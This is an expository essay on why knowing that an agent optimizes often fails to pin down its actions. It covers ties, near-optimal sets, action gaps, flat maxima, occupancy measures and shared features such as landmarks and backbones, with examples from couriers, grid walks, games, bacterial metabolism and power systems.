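# Near-optimal alternatives and tie-breaking as limits on predicting optimizers

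## What it means to predict an optimizer

An optimizer is an agent that chooses actions because they score well on an objective, which is a measure that ranks outcomes from worse to better. Profit-seeking firms, chess programs, foraging animals and trained AI systems all fit this description to some degree. People predict them all the same way, by working out which action would score best and expecting the agent to take it. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) gave the example of an economist who knows that a firm maximizes profit. The economist can often predict how the firm will change its prices after the government taxes its products, while knowing hardly anything about how the firm makes decisions.

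Several actions may score equally well, or so nearly equally that the difference hardly matters. A predictor who knows that the agent optimizes can then rule out the worse actions, but can't tell which of the remaining ones the agent will take.

The size of the gap depends on the task. If Black has thirty legal moves in a chess position, and all but one let White force checkmate while the last holds the draw, anyone who can work this out knows which move a perfect player will make. But if a perfect optimizer is asked for a short story about a lighthouse, and its objective gives full marks to any well-made story of about a thousand words on that theme, the predictor can count only on the lighthouse and the length. The predictor can't know the keeper's name, the weather, the opening sentence or the ending, because an enormous number of stories would earn full marks.

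For most tasks, assuming that an agent optimizes narrows down what it might do without identifying a single action. Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that a typical chess position offers a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Assuming that an opponent is competent therefore rules out most moves but rarely leaves only one.

### Objective, policy, value and tolerance

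A small invented case is enough to fix the vocabulary. A courier takes one parcel across a river every morning. The river is calm on half of the mornings and in flood on the other half, and the courier can see which before setting out. The objective awards points for a fast and safe delivery:

| Morning | North bridge | South bridge | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Flood | 8 | 2 | 0 |

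A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probabilities, in each situation. "South bridge when calm, north bridge in flood" is a policy. With three crossings and two kinds of morning, there are nine policies without randomness. The value of a policy is its average score, here in points per morning. Two of the nine are optimal, meaning they have the highest value, which is 9. Both use the north bridge in floods, and they differ only in which bridge they use on calm mornings. Taking the ferry on calm mornings and the north bridge in floods earns 8.5. The other six use a different crossing in floods and earn 6 or less.

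The near-optimal set contains every policy whose value falls short of the best value by no more than a tolerance, ε. For agents that act over many steps, *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) expresses this set as the policies π in some class F for which V\* − V(π) ≤ ε, where V\* is the best value and V(π) is the value of π. The set depends on F as well as ε, because F may contain all policies, only those without randomness, or only those that a particular training procedure produces. With ε at zero and no randomness allowed, the courier has two policies to choose from. If the courier may also randomize, every way of dividing the calm mornings between the two bridges is optimal too, and the set becomes infinite.

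Raising ε to half a point makes the policy with the calm-morning ferry count as near-optimal, along with some policies that gamble during floods. For example, a policy that uses the south bridge in one flood out of six loses 6 points each time, an average of exactly half a point per morning.

Because value is an average, a small tolerance can permit very bad behavior in rare situations. Suppose floods came on one morning in a hundred. A courier who took the ferry in every flood, for 0 points instead of 8, would lose only 0.08 points per morning on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. A predictor who knew only that the courier was within 0.1 of the best could predict a good deal about what the courier does on calm mornings but nothing about what the courier does in floods.

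Machine-learning researchers usually call a near-optimal set a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different input features. A large set poses little difficulty for a predictor if its members nearly always agree. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) reserves the name for policies that behave identically but differ internally, for instance when one network relies most on a fuel reading and another on position. This excludes the more familiar case of several optimal policies for one objective, which typically visit different states or take different actions. The familiar case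 is harder for a predictor of behavior, because purely internal differences matter only once the environment changes enough for them to affect what the policies do.

The last term, the tie-breaking rule, is whatever determines which of several equal or nearly equal actions the agent takes, whether or not anyone designed it. On calm mornings it might be an instruction from the dispatcher, a coin flip, a habit of turning left, or the order in which a route planner lists the bridges, none of which appears in the table of scores.

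### Five targets for a prediction

Whether the courier is predictable depends on what the predictor is trying to predict. Suppose a reliable forecast shows three calm mornings and two in flood over the next five. The courier optimizes perfectly, and the predictor knows the whole table but nothing about how the courier breaks ties.

One thing to predict about an optimizer is its next action. The predictor can tell that the courier will take the north bridge if tomorrow brings a flood, but can only rule out the ferry if tomorrow is calm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls an agent strongly predictable in a situation when the observer can rule out every action but one, as in the flood, and weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one, as in calm weather. Weak predictability can be enough if the action ruled out is the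 dangerous one.

Predicting the whole course of action is harder, because each tie multiplies the number of best courses. Three calm mornings, each with two equally good bridges, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 best courses for the week, and a fourth would make it 16.

The probabilities of actions are another target for prediction. An optimal courier may use the north bridge on all calm mornings, on none, or on any share of them, so the objective leaves the probabilities as open as the actions. If the predictor learns that the courier tosses a fair coin, the probabilities are known to be one half each, but the next calm crossing is as hard to guess as before. If the courier instead always turns left, the courier's probabilities are one and zero, and a predictor who answers "fifty-fifty" is reporting ignorance of the habit.

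A predictor can assert a property without knowing the tie-breaking rule if every policy in the near-optimal set has it. Such a property is a shared feature. For example, all eight of the courier's courses use the north bridge in both floods, and none includes the ferry. As the tolerance grows, fewer features are shared. With a tolerance of half a point, the courier might well take the ferry on a calm morning.

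The predictor can also say in advance that the week will end with five deliveries and 46 points, without knowing which of the eight courses will produce that total. Near-optimality guarantees something similar by definition, since every policy in the set has a value within ε of the best. But the guarantee covers only what the objective scores, so the predictor can't foresee other results of the week, such as which bridge the courier will use more.

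The same pattern appears outside invented examples. Dennett pointed out that a forecaster who treats people as rational agents cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but can be very confident that the politician will side with the unions against the party. Dennett counted this neglect of detail as a strength. There are indefinitely many ways to move one's fingers and use one's voice while ordering 500 shares by telephone, and the market responds in just about the same way to all of them, so a forecaster who ignores the differences can go on to predict what happens next. Similarly, someone who overhears one side of a phone call about a person coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine can predict that a car will arrive in the drive with two people and the bottle, without considering the route.

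*When Rationality Fails* (Elster 2012) distinguishes indeterminate theories, which yield no unique prediction, from inadequate ones, whose predictions turn out false. Inadequacy is the worse fault. An indeterminate theory still has some explanatory power if it excludes at least one possibility, and it can be supplemented with other considerations, whereas an inadequate theory has to be changed or replaced. If the courier takes the south bridge on a calm morning, the choice shows only that the theory of optimization was indeterminate, but taking it in a flood would show that the predictor was wrong about the courier or about the table.

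### Three sources of uncertainty

A predictor may fail to name an agent's next action because it does not know the agent's goal or picture of the world. Bellot and colleagues construct a case in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI could have either of two internal models of the patients, which match on everything an observer could see during training. The hospital then plans to use the system on patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.8, while under the other the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. The system has a clear best action in both cases, so there is no tie, but the observer cannot tell which model it has. Watching the system across more environments can narrow the possibilities.

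A predictor can also know the goal but be unable to compute the optimum. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about minds greater than his own. Its main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they still expected it to win.

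The article illustrates the point with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random according to the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your expectations about the next move are identical for the two players, but your expectations about the end of the game are quite different. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the one you had in mind, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay in the Sequences, has a similar puzzle about Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, in which a weak player trying to guess the best move would guess the same for both. The weak player's belief that Kasparov is stronger must therefore affect other predictions, most obviously the prediction of who wins. More computing power would reduce this kind of uncertainty about moves, and a predictor who could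 search as deeply as Deep Blue would eliminate most of it.

Neither remedy helps with a tie. A predictor who knows the courier's goal and has computed every value in the table still can't tell which of two bridges the courier will take on a calm morning. To predict that, they also need to know the courier's tie-breaking rule, which is not part of the objective. This is the least studied of the three kinds of uncertainty, and one might give two reasons for not studying it.

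Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties make prediction difficult in much the same way. The LessWrong article sets exact ties aside for Deep Blue because they are unlikely when a program searches deeply and scores positions to many decimal places. That is reasonable, but an agent may be unable to tell two close values apart. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a threshold, under which the observer can rule out an action only if some alternative beats it by more than a set amount. If the courier has a threshold of one point, the observer can no longer rule out the ferry on calm mornings, when it trails the bridges by exactly one point. The flood prediction stands because the gap there is six points. Even if the agent can distinguish values perfectly, the predictor needs estimates more accurate than the gap between the two best actions, which may not be achievable for a near-tie.

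The other reason is that ties do not matter to the agent, though they can matter to a predictor. Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, passes over cases with several optimal options as "mostly trivial" and turns to cases where no optimal option exists, for instance because a person cannot rank the options. The courier scores 10 on either bridge, but a predictor may need to know which one the courier will take. If the legal philosopher Joseph Raz was right, such cases are not rare. Bridges (2023) reports in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* that Raz thought people in normal circumstances find several options supported by reasons, and none supported more strongly than the rest.

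Raz's description covers two conditions that Elster distinguishes. Someone who is indifferent between two options regards each as at least as good as the other. Their choice is hard to predict, but if their preferences are consistent, they will choose whichever option gains even a small bonus. Someone who cannot compare two careers is also hard to predict, and may remain just as undecided after one employer adds a small bonus.

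A tie reveals an agent's inner workings. Simon described how strain does this, using the example of a bridge that in ordinary use is simply a level surface and reveals the properties of its materials only when overloaded. An easy task can have a similar effect because many actions may score equally well. Two agents with different mechanisms can then both perform perfectly and still act differently, because of their construction, their history or a random draw.

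A predictor can first measure how much freedom the task leaves, then find what all the good policies share, since those features are safe to predict regardless of the agent's internal workings. Next, the predictor can look for what breaks the remaining ties, allow for agents that randomize, and score the prediction against what the agent does.

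## Measuring how many policies are nearly optimal

The courier had only nine deterministic policies, so a predictor could list them all and see which were nearly optimal. Most tasks allow far too many policies for that. The near-optimal set is still all policies π with V\* − V(π) ≤ ε, but the predictor has to work out its size and variety from the structure of the task.

The predictor also has to choose ε, and there are two reasons to set it above zero. First, agents often ignore small gains. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a wheat trader who could raise the market price very slightly by holding back some wheat, but won't take the time to work out how to gain a few cents. The traditional theory of competitive markets assumes that traders ignore such opportunities, so it is already a theory of approximate optimization. Second, if the predictor's estimate of each policy's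 value could be off by as much as δ, a truly optimal policy can appear to fall short of the best by up to 2δ, and a smaller ε might exclude the policy that the agent actually follows.

### Action gaps

The action gap in a situation is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The courier's action gap is 6 points in a flood and zero on a calm morning.

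If the gap is large at every step, a near-optimal agent can't afford many departures from the best course. Write V\*(s) for the best value obtainable from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a there and acting optimally from then on. Taking a costs the agent V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for the best action. The performance difference lemma, which *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses in its proofs, equates a policy's total shortfall with the expected sum of these costs over all the steps that the policy takes:

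V\* − V(π) = E[ Σ ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ) ]

If every action gap is at least Δ, each suboptimal action reduces value by at least Δ. A policy whose value is within ε of the best therefore takes at most ε/Δ suboptimal actions on average.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 20 decisions per run, each wrong decision lowers its score by at least 5 points, and its average score is within 1 point of the best possible. The robot then makes at most 0.2 wrong decisions per run on average, so at least 80% of its runs contain none. Someone who has worked out the best decisions can therefore correctly predict all 20 in at least 80% of runs, without knowing how the robot works.

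Errors in the agent's own value estimates also matter less when the action gap is large. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) proves that if an agent's learned estimates err by at most Λ, the action that looks best to the agent is at most 2Λ worse than the true best, since the agent may overrate the action it chooses by Λ and underrate the best one by Λ. If the action gap is above 2Λ, the agent will therefore take the best action. A predictor whose own estimates err by up to Λ′ can be sure of this only if the gap it estimates is larger than 2Λ + 2Λ′.

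*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that an agent learning a task is likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but loses little by choosing the worse one. When the gap is large, a mistake does more harm but is unlikely. For someone predicting which action the agent will take, a wrong guess is equally wrong whether the gap is small or large. The paper describes how hard a task is to learn by how these gaps are distributed across situations, and a predictor can use the same distribution to find out how often the gap will be too small to predict the action.

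An agent can be more predictable than its task suggests, because some training methods deliberately widen the gap between the agent's estimates of how good each action is, so that small errors don't change its choice. An observer who could read those estimates would see a clear favorite even where the best actions are almost equally good. In one experiment in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), one such method produced an average gap of 15.71, against 1.65 for the standard method. The paper also warns that widening the gap can slow learning when the action the agent currently favors isn't actually the best.

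### Counting routes on a grid

Even a simple task can have many optimal policies when action gaps are zero. Suppose a walker on a grid must reach a goal 10 cells east and 10 cells north in as few steps as possible. Every shortest route has 10 steps east and 10 steps north, and the routes differ only in the order of those steps. There are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 steps go east.

With 10% slack, the walker may take 22 steps instead of 20, which leaves room for one step in the wrong direction and one to make up for it. On an unbounded grid, this adds 15,519,504 walks, 84 times the number of shortest routes. Of these, 739,024 reach the goal after 20 steps, step off it and come back. Without them, there are still 80 times as many added walks as shortest routes.

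If all the shortest routes are equally likely, a predictor who names one has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being right. Predicting where the walker will be halfway is much easier. After 10 steps, the walker must be in one of 11 cells along a diagonal. There are 252 ways to reach the middle cell and 252 ways to continue from it to the goal, so 252 × 252 = 63,504 routes pass through it, or 34% of the total. The middle cell and its two neighbors on the diagonal together account for 82% of routes. Only one route passes through each end cell.

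The 34% assumes that ties are broken by choosing each shortest route with equal probability, which does not follow from the objective. A walker who tosses a fair coin at each step until level with the goal in one direction is also optimal, but will be in the middle cell after 10 steps only about 25% of the time. A walker who always goes east first will never be there. The objective alone does imply that the walker will be somewhere on the diagonal after 10 steps.

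### Flat maxima

Agents often choose from a continuous range, such as when they set a price, a speed or a dose. Such a range has no second-best action, and therefore no action gap, because for any option short of the best, another is closer to it.

Near the peak of a smooth curve, the loss from missing the peak grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 1 − p units at price p, for a profit of p(1 − p). The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25. A price of 0.45 is 10% lower but earns 0.2475, only 1% less.

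The same relation makes it hard to narrow the prediction by assuming a better optimizer. A seller who tolerates a loss of 1% could set any price from 0.45 to 0.55, and one who tolerates a loss of only 0.01% could set any price from 0.495 to 0.505. The tolerance is 100 times smaller, but the range of prices is only ten times narrower.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, described such flat maxima in psychology experiments and wrote that people had rediscovered them, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". Experimenters paid participants for correct answers, assumed that the participants would respond in the way that earned the most, and used the responses to infer what they had perceived. In one of the paper's examples, a participant has to say which of two objects is brighter, and picks the first if the probability they assign to its being brighter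 is above some cutoff. With equal rewards for both kinds of correct answer, the best cutoff is one half. But if all probabilities come up equally often, any cutoff from one quarter to three quarters reduces expected earnings by at most about 8%. Drawing a new cutoff at random on every trial reduces them by no more than 12%.

A deviation that barely reduces an agent's payoff can badly mislead an observer. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated the effect of a drifting cutoff in a task where participants try to tell a signal from noise. The drift can make a participant appear 30% less sensitive to the signal than they are, but it costs them less than a tenth of a cent per trial when a correct answer is worth one cent more than a wrong one.

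Higher stakes make an agent easier to predict only if the loss it tolerates is a fixed sum of money. If all the payoffs are multiplied by 100, such an agent has to stay ten times closer to the best cutoff. An agent that tolerates a loss of 1% is as hard to predict as before, because the percentage loss from a poor cutoff doesn't change. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recommended larger payoffs because people receive their earnings in money, not percentages.

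Some of the deviations were systematic. In several experiments that von Winterfeldt and Edwards reviewed, participants chose cutoffs between the one that would earn the most and the one that would produce the fewest errors. Someone who knew this could predict the responses better than someone who knew only the payoffs. However, von Winterfeldt and Edwards acknowledged that they couldn't cite a body of experiments that separated the effects of flat maxima from those of everything else in the task.

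*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats flatness as an advantage for people who build forecasting systems. If several models perform about equally well, the builder can choose the one that is cheapest to develop or easiest to use. Someone predicting that choice would need to know each model's development cost and ease of use, which the performance measure doesn't include.

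Economists have studied the same effect as near-rational behavior, an idea George Akerlof and Janet Yellen introduced in 1985. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations the Implications of Near Rationality* summarizes their definition. A response to a shock is near-rational if the agent's loss, compared with full maximization, is second order, meaning that it shrinks with the square of the shock's size. Akerlof and Yellen showed that if some firms follow a near-rational rule of thumb, a change in the money supply can have a first-order effect on the economy, meaning one proportional to the change.

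Suppose demand rises so that the seller can sell 1.1 − p units at price p. The best price rises to 0.55, but the seller leaves it at 0.50. Profit is then 0.30 instead of 0.3025, a loss of less than 1%, while sales are 0.60 units instead of 0.55, which is 9% more. A forecaster who assumed perfect optimization would predict the seller's profit almost exactly but substantially underestimate its sales.

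### The ceiling on prediction

If an agent is equally likely to take any of k actions, and the predictor has no further information, the best guess is right 1/k of the time. If the agent faces T such ties and settles each independently, the chance of guessing the whole sequence is (1/k)^T. For the courier's three calm mornings, with a fair coin toss on each, the chance is 1 in 8. For ten calm mornings it would be 1 in 1,024, although the predictor would still get about half of the individual crossings right.

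When the actions aren't equally likely, the best possible prediction accuracy is the probability of the most likely one. If a courier takes the north bridge on 90% of calm mornings, independently each time, the best guess is right 90% of the time for one calm morning but only 35% of the time for a sequence of ten. Some of the coin-tossing walker's routes are also more likely than others. The route that goes 10 steps east and then straight north has a probability of 1 in 1,024, because the walker stops tossing the coin once level with the goal. That is about 180 times the probability each route would have if all the shortest routes were equally likely.

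Whether the choices are independent matters just as much. Suppose the courier tosses a coin to choose a bridge on the first calm morning and uses that bridge on every calm morning after that. A predictor then has a one-half chance of predicting the whole sequence in advance, however long it is, and can get every later crossing right after seeing the first.

### Counting policies by how differently they behave

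The number of near-optimal policies can exaggerate how much freedom an agent has. If the courier can randomize, there are infinitely many optimal policies, but using the north bridge on 50% of calm mornings is hardly different from using it on 51%. A predictor therefore needs to measure how much two policies differ.

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. In the version that Shihab and colleagues use, later steps count for less:

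d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t · Pr(the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly the weight declines at later steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. A courier who always uses the north bridge has an occupancy of one half for "calm, north" and one half for "flood, north". A courier who uses the south bridge only in calm weather has one half for "calm, south" and one half for "flood, north". A policy's average score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average score.

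The total variation distance between two occupancy measures is the share of the total that must be moved to turn one measure into the other. For these two couriers it is one half, because they differ on calm mornings and agree in floods.

Shihab and colleagues define occupancy Rashomon capacity by grouping near-optimal policies whose occupancy measures are close together. Every member of a group must lie within 1/H of the group's center, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of groups that covers the near-optimal set, so each additional unit of capacity means twice as many groups.

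When γ is 0.9, H is 10 and each member of a group can be at most 0.1 from the group's center. The courier's two deterministic optimal policies need separate groups, so the capacity is log₂ 2 = 1. If the courier can also choose between the two bridges at random, with any probabilities, there are infinitely many optimal policies, but three groups cover them all, so the capacity rises only to log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Policies that differ only internally, like the networks that Gross and colleagues trained to behave identically, don't increase the capacity.

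Like an average score, the measure gives little weight to rare situations. If floods came on one morning in a hundred, a courier who took the ferry on every flood morning would be only 0.01 away from one who always used the north bridge, and the two would fit into one group. Occupancy measures also leave out what an agent would do in situations it never reaches, and they don't record the order of events. A courier who alternates between the bridges on calm mornings has nearly the same occupancy measure as one who tosses a coin, but anyone who saw the last calm crossing can predict the next one only for the courier who alternates.

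A high capacity doesn't necessarily make a particular agent's policy hard to discover. Shihab and colleagues point out that if someone can query a policy for its action in any cell of a grid, they can start at the first cell, follow each action to the next cell, and learn the whole route. The walker's route would take 20 queries, even though 184,756 routes are possible. Querying becomes slow when the policies differ only in a few hidden places, and the paper derives bounds on the work of auditing in that case.

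### Variety at different levels of skill

Games provide evidence about how much variety remains among agents as they improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studied board games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and small versions of Go and Hex. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so the researchers sampled them. They used two standard search methods to create about 1,000 agents per game, varying the random seeds and how far the agents searched. Some agents tried to lose, so that the sample would include very bad play.

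The researchers calculated how every agent fared against every other, then looked for a mixture of agents that nothing else in the sample could beat on average. The agents in this mixture formed the top group. The researchers removed them, found the corresponding mixture among the rest, and continued until no agents were left. They called each group a Nash cluster and used its size to measure variety at that level of skill. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, form a cluster of three, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other.

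The clusters were largest at middling levels of skill and much smaller among the best and worst agents, forming the shape of a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that ordinary players have many styles, each beating some and losing to others, while results among the strongest players depend mostly on skill. Some variety remained among the best agents even in Go on a three-by-three board, which the researchers attribute partly to the game's symmetries.

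Variety can also grow with skill. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The clusters kept growing as the agents improved. All the battlefields count equally, so a strong player has to vary which ones get the most troops, or an opponent could exploit the pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues class Blotto as a game that theorists designed for study, rather than one that people play for enjoyment.

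The board-game results come from small boards and artificial players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that programs may play quite differently from people, and analyzed more than one billion online chess games between humans. They measured cluster sizes and counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both measures peaked at ratings of around 1300 to 1700 and fell toward both ends of the scale. Most players are rated in that range, so the peak may partly reflect the number of players at each level. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

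The evidence for the video game StarCraft II is weaker. Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and acknowledged that this sample may reflect how AlphaStar was trained more than the game itself. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) later found that in the AlphaStar data, unlike in Hex, the number of cyclical relations correlated strongly with the agents' strength.

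Ratings are also an imperfect measure of skill. The Elo system, which is used in chess, assumes that A's advantage over C equals A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail to rank players in order of strength even in some simple games without cycles. Studies that sort players by rating may therefore place some of them at the wrong level.

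These studies infer variety from results, which is their most important limitation for predicting moves. Two players can have the same record against every opponent and still choose different moves, so a narrow top doesn't mean that the best players all play alike. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a perfect player can open on any of the nine squares and still guarantee at least a draw.

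## Finding what all near-optimal policies share

A predictor that knows an agent's objective can find what is safe to predict however the agent breaks ties. The predictor expresses a feature of the agent's behavior as a number, such as the share of calm mornings on which the courier takes the ferry, and finds the smallest and largest values that number can have among all the policies within the tolerance. If the two values are equal, the feature is certain; otherwise, the prediction is the range between them.

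For a feature f, this means solving two problems:

minimize f(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V\* − ε

maximize f(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V\* − ε

The agent's objective has become a constraint, and the feature has taken its place as the quantity to minimize or maximize. For a courier who may randomize, the results are:

| Feature | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Share of floods on the north bridge | 1 | 5/6 to 1 |
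| Share of calm mornings on the ferry | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of calm mornings on the north bridge | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

As the tolerance grows, the flood prediction weakens only slightly while the ferry prediction fails, because a wrong crossing is much worse in a flood than on a calm morning. The last feature was never predictable from the objective.

### Turning the search into a linear program

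The courier's table is small enough to work out by hand. For larger tasks, the predictor can often use a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Computers can solve very large linear programs quickly.

The trick is to search over occupancy measures instead of policies. The unknowns are the numbers d(s, a), the weight that a policy gives to taking action a in situation s. Shihab and colleagues give the standard conditions for these numbers to describe a possible policy. None may be negative, and for every situation s:

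Σ\_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ\_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that the agent starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in situation s′ leads to s. The total weight of s, on the left, equals the weight that starts there plus the weight that arrives from elsewhere.

The value of a policy is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the reward. If the feature is also a weighted sum, Σ d(s, a) f(s, a), the whole problem is linear:

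minimize or maximize Σ d(s, a) f(s, a)

subject to the conditions above and Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V\* − ε

One linear program finds V\*, and each feature then requires two more. To recover a policy from a solution, the predictor divides d(s, a) by the total weight of s, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

Some features are not weighted sums, such as whether a robot ever enters a room, where a second visit adds nothing. The predictor can handle this one by adding to each situation's description whether the robot has already been in the room, and counting only first visits. Each such addition can double the number of situations.

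A mixture of two near-optimal occupancy measures is also near-optimal, so every value between the minimum and the maximum comes from some near-optimal policy. This requires an agent that can randomize. A courier who never randomizes uses the north bridge on all calm mornings or on none, so only the endpoints of the range from 0 to 1 can occur. But leaving out policies can't widen the range, so a feature that the linear program shows is certain for all near-optimal policies is also certain for any subset of them.

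### A wall with one door

Suppose a wall runs along the diagonal that the walker reaches after 10 steps, blocking all 11 cells except the middle one, where there is a door. The shortest routes still take 20 steps, and 63,504 of the original 184,756 remain, all of which go through the door. We can therefore predict that the walker will use the door, even though a guess at its full route would almost certainly be wrong. The tie-breaking rule no longer affects the chance that the walker crosses the middle cell, as it did without the wall.

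To find out how much tolerance this prediction can withstand, the predictor can close the door and find the shortest remaining route. On an unbounded grid, the walker can go around either end of the wall in 24 steps, four more than with the door open. A walker who never takes more than 22 steps must therefore use the door, but one who only has to average 22 steps can go around the wall half the time. In general, a walker who averages at most ε extra steps uses the door with probability at least 1 − ε/4. The four extra steps work like an action gap, except that they measure the loss from avoiding a feature over the whole route instead of the loss from one bad action.

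Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions leading to a goal, have a similar concept called a landmark, a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If a parcel is in a locked room that only one key opens, having the key is a landmark for delivering the parcel. Landmarks hold even in very wasteful plans, so a predictor who relies on one only needs to assume that the agent will succeed. The door in the wall is not a landmark if the walker can go around the wall, even though every route of up to 22 steps uses the door.

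Proving that a fact is a landmark can be as hard as solving the planning problem. Planning programs therefore often look for landmarks in a simplified task where actions never undo anything. For example, a robot that has picked up a key and put it down still counts as holding it. Every real plan also works in the simplified task, so any fact that all simplified plans require is also a landmark in the real task. This method can still miss some of the real task's landmarks.

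In combinatorial optimization, which studies problems with a finite number of possible solutions, the backbone is the set of variables that have the same value in every optimal solution. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and is choosing among a 6-kilogram tent worth 12 points, two 4-kilogram blankets worth 5 points each, and a 3-kilogram lantern worth 2 points. The best load is the tent and either blanket, for 17 points. The tent and the lantern are in the backbone, because every optimal load includes the tent and leaves out the lantern. Neither blanket is in the backbone, but the hiker will pack exactly one of them, so a sum of variables can be predictable even when the individual variables aren't.

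The two backbone predictions differ in strength. The best load with the lantern is worth 14 points, so the prediction that the hiker will leave it behind holds only for tolerances below 3. The best load without the tent is worth only 10, so the prediction that the hiker will pack the tent holds for any tolerance below 7. Because the hiker can't pack half a tent, a linear program isn't enough here, and problems with indivisible items can take much longer to solve.

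### Which reactions a growing bacterium must use

Biologists apply the procedure to metabolism. They often treat a bacterium as an optimizer that grows as fast as its food allows, reasoning that natural selection favors fast growth. A policy corresponds to a list of fluxes, the rates of all the chemical reactions in the cell. The cell must produce each substance inside it as fast as it uses that substance up, which gives one linear equation per substance, like the equations for occupancy measures. Growth is also a weighted sum of fluxes, so a linear program can find the maximum growth rate.

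Many different lists of fluxes usually achieve that maximum. In *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, Mahadevan and Schilling (2003) studied how far each flux can vary among these lists in a model of the bacterium *E. coli* growing on glucose, lactate or acetate. Their method, flux variability analysis, finds the minimum and maximum of every flux while holding growth at or near its highest rate. An example in *Escher-FBA*, a web application for such models, holds growth just below the maximum. The flux through one step in the breakdown of glucose must then lie between 15.44 and 16.68 units. An alternative pathway called the glyoxylate shunt can run at anything from 0 to 2.64 units, so assuming fast growth doesn't determine whether the cell uses it.

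Reed and Palsson (2004) ran a much larger analysis in *Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States*. Their model had 931 internal reactions, and they simulated growth in 136 environments, 88 with oxygen and 48 without, each with a single carbon source. They listed up to 500 optimal solutions per environment, 56,756 in all, and checked them against flux variability analysis.

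Most of the metabolism was predictable. In an average environment, only 49 fluxes could vary without reducing growth. Across all the environments, 201 reactions ran in every optimal solution and 351 ran in none, including 185 that could not run in the model under any conditions. What the cell took in and released was even more predictable, varying among optimal solutions in only 2 of the 136 environments. An outside observer could therefore predict nearly everything they would see but would still be unsure about some of the chemistry inside.

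Reed and Palsson then let growth in the 88 environments with oxygen fall to 99%, 90%, 50% and 25% of its maximum. At the 99% level, 147 reactions that never ran in any optimal solution could run. Lowering growth further added no more. A wasteful reaction barely reduces growth if it runs slowly enough, so even a tiny tolerance permits it. In such models, a prediction that something will happen only a little can be much more reliable than a prediction that it will never happen.

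A prediction that something must happen can also be fragile. When the simulated bacteria grew on glucose without oxygen, every optimal solution used the same reaction to transport glycolate. Deleting that reaction lowered the maximum growth rate by only 0.1%. As with the door in the wall, the predictor needs to know both that every optimal solution has the feature and how much the agent would lose without it.

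### What a cheap power system must contain

Energy researchers call their version of the procedure "modeling to generate alternatives." They developed it mainly to advise planners, who may accept a slightly more expensive power system if, for example, people living near the proposed wind turbines object. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) calls investments that appear in every near-optimal system "must-haves" and those that appear in none "must-avoids."

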